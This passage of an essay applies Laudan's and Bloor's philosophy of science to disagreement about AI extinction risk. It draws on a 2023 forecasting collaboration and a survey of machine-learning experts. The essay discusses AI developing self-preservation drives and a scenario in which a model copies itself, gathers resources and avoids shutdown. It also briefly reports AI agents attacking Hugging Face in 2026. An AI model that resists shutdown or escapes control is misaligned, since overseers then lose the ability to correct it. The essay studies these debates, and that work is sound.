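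The Institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range judgement to trust, but it found almost no correlation between people's accuracy and their views on long-term risk. So few questions have been settled, and the scores are so similar, that a real connection might not have shown up yet. For now, Laudan cannot use the scores to say that one side has the better method.

### The search for the source of the disagreement

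In April and May 2023, the Institute tried again with 22 people, partly to answer the critics of the tournament. Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in 2024. They chose eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament and explained themselves well. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who were expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them.

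Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other group in which they had to summarise each other's views. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them gave the political response to AI as their reason, not anything the sceptics had said.

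Laudan can explain why the groups stayed so far apart without supposing that anyone reasoned badly. If people agree on how strongly each piece of evidence counts, the ratio between their odds stays the same as the evidence comes in, as it did for the two chemists who began with different odds on oxygen. The median concerned participant's odds of catastrophe were about 330 times the median sceptic's at the start and still about 210 times at the end. But this explanation attributes nearly all of the final gap to the participants' starting assumptions, so we need to know where those came from.

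Misunderstanding seems to have played only a small part in the dispute, since each group could list most of the other's arguments. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary left out one of the concerned group's arguments, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics had argued instead that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out.

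This choice can make a large difference. Suppose extinction requires four steps, each with a 30% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of extinction is then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8%. Now suppose survival requires three things, each with a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of survival is then about 34%, which leaves 66% for extinction. None of the individual figures looks extreme. A consistent forecaster cannot accept both results, but she may well trust whichever calculation she tried first.

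The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring them closer together. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. If it happened, the median sceptic would raise her forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, which is still far below the other group's forecast. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 did some of these things, though OpenAI was able to stop them.

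Another question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten participants said such growth would make them more worried about catastrophe, eight said less, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people had powerful AI under control, while others took it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming. This fits Barnes and Bloor's remark that one thing is evidence for another only given certain assumptions. But both groups were split, so group membership does not explain people's answers.

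The two sides were closer in their views than in their headline numbers. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI, and the concerned group gave 40%. They differed mainly about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

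Rosenberg and colleagues trace this to more general habits of thought. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, and started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. Laudan could cite these as each side's reasons. But the researchers say they do not know why people prefer one way of reasoning to the other, and suggest a mixture of knowledge about AI, professional training, personality and social incentives. Bloor would investigate most of these factors.

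Bloor could also point to whom the participants trusted. The researchers asked how people would react if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk. This was among the most informative questions in the project for the concerned group, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered it said such a change would not affect their forecasts at all. The sceptics would have found a change of mind among superforecasters most informative.

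Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants would probably have taken such a change of mind as a sign of new evidence, rather than just conforming. As with the newcomers at an AI company, that is a good reason only if they had grounds for their trust. But the accuracy scores give neither group much reason to trust its own people over the other side's, so something else, perhaps loyalty or a shared style of argument, must help explain why each did.

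The project also casts some doubt on whether even thoughtful people, writing at the time, reliably report the reasons that produced their beliefs. Concerned participants often said that particular new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, yet some lowered their forecasts substantially that spring because politicians were paying attention.

### Disagreement among AI experts

Most of the sceptics in that project were generalists, but people who know AI well also disagree about the risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites a survey, much larger than his own, in which roughly 40% of AI researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. In his survey, he asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning what lay behind such differences.

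Field found two clusters of opinion. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to agree that we can always turn off a badly behaved system. Others expected advanced AI to act as an agent and develop a drive to preserve itself. The second group knew more about AI safety research. For example, 41% of those less familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than ourselves, thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 15% of those who knew the term fairly well.

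Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. Laudan would welcome that explanation because it attributes the dispute to a difference in evidence. But the correlations are weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. People who are already worried are also more likely to read about safety. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well, but 51% expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, so many of them had the idea without knowing the term well.

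The sample has problems too. About one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Safety researchers made up 9% of the respondents, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. If they agreed with one another, it may be because they had read the same papers or spent a summer together.

Field did randomly assign which of four short texts each respondent read. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, and he could not show that the choice of text made any difference. This suggests that a few minutes with a new argument do little to change an expert's mind, but the experiment didn't test the effect of spending years in a community.

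To measure that, researchers would have to assign newcomers to communities at random, say half to a safety laboratory and half to a team of superforecasters, and compare their opinions a few years later. Neither Field nor the Institute did this. Historians might find a rough substitute, such as doctoral students who had to change supervisors for reasons unrelated to their views. Until someone does this, Bloor's claim that communities shape these forecasts is plausible but untested, as is the rival claim that people choose communities that suit the opinions they already have.

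### Who is to judge?

As the case of Hubinger and Franzen showed, a historian's own opinion of the danger may bias her appraisal. A historian of chemistry can be fairly relaxed about judging the phlogiston dispute, because nobody's safety or salary now depends on it. A historian of AI risk may be afraid for her children or own shares in an AI company. If she finds good reasons only on her own side, sociologists who follow the rule will study only her opponents.

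Field's survey shows how easily this could happen. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less than others about some standard machine learning ideas, which Field attributes to their interest in future systems rather than present ones. But when sceptics knew less about safety research, he suggested that their ignorance might be the source of their scepticism. A sceptic could reverse both explanations, saying that people worry because they don't understand machine learning, and that sceptics haven't read the safety literature because they are busy with existing systems. The survey results are consistent with either account. Field also warns against undue alarm, but his sympathies may have influenced which group's ignorance he thought needed attention.

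The comments on the Institute's summary contain a similar case from the other side. One reader said the concerned group's arguments were long because someone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. Another reader thought this was probably right, but added that AI safety people were likely to be biased, since if they are right they are among the most important people in history. He thought the superforecasters had little to lose by admitting a risk of 2 or 3%. But a superforecaster may have a reputation for not getting carried away, and might also find it awkward to admit being wrong by a factor of twenty.

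Laudan's best answer is that the historian must state her standards and let others challenge them. If she says that the sceptics relied too much on precedent, she has to explain how much reliance would be reasonable, and then ask whether the concerned group's comparison with extinct mammals meets the same standard. Her critics can then check whether she has applied it evenly. This is a real safeguard, and Bloor's approach needs one too, because a historian who announces no verdict may still have a private opinion, which may lead her to spend far more time investigating one side's funding than the other's.

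But open standards work best when both sides accept them. Newton's followers and Descartes's agreed that measurements should settle their dispute over the shape of the earth. In the dispute over AI, people disagree about how much weight to give a theoretical argument when there is no close precedent, so a historian who adopts a standard for this has already taken a side. She could use only standards that everyone shares, such as being consistent and knowing the opposing case, but most participants in the 2023 project would probably meet them. She would then have to call both sides reasonable. Under the rule, sociologists would not try to explain either set of forecasts, even though the researchers were asking why the two groups reason so differently.

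Laudan could still let sociologists explain the habits of thought behind the forecasts if people had picked up those habits without reflection. A superforecaster may trust precedent because years of scored forecasts have taught her that it works, which is a good reason, or because everyone she forecasts with trusts it. A historian would have to investigate both possibilities.

Bloor would have her study both groups in the same way, whatever her own opinion of the danger. She would ask how Open Philanthropy's money and recommendations affected the concerned group and what superforecasters gain from a reputation for caution. She would also examine the arguments on both sides.

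The drawback is that many readers want to know whether they should be worried. A minister deciding whether to restrict the training of new AI models needs an estimate of the risk, which a history of how one group arrived at 20% and another at 0.12% does not provide. Bloor could fairly reply that estimating the risk is a job for people who study AI. But some readers will take a social explanation of both forecasts as a reason to ignore both, even though a forecast with social causes can still be well supported.

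The minister may not need to decide who is right. Many of the sceptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high. One said that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.
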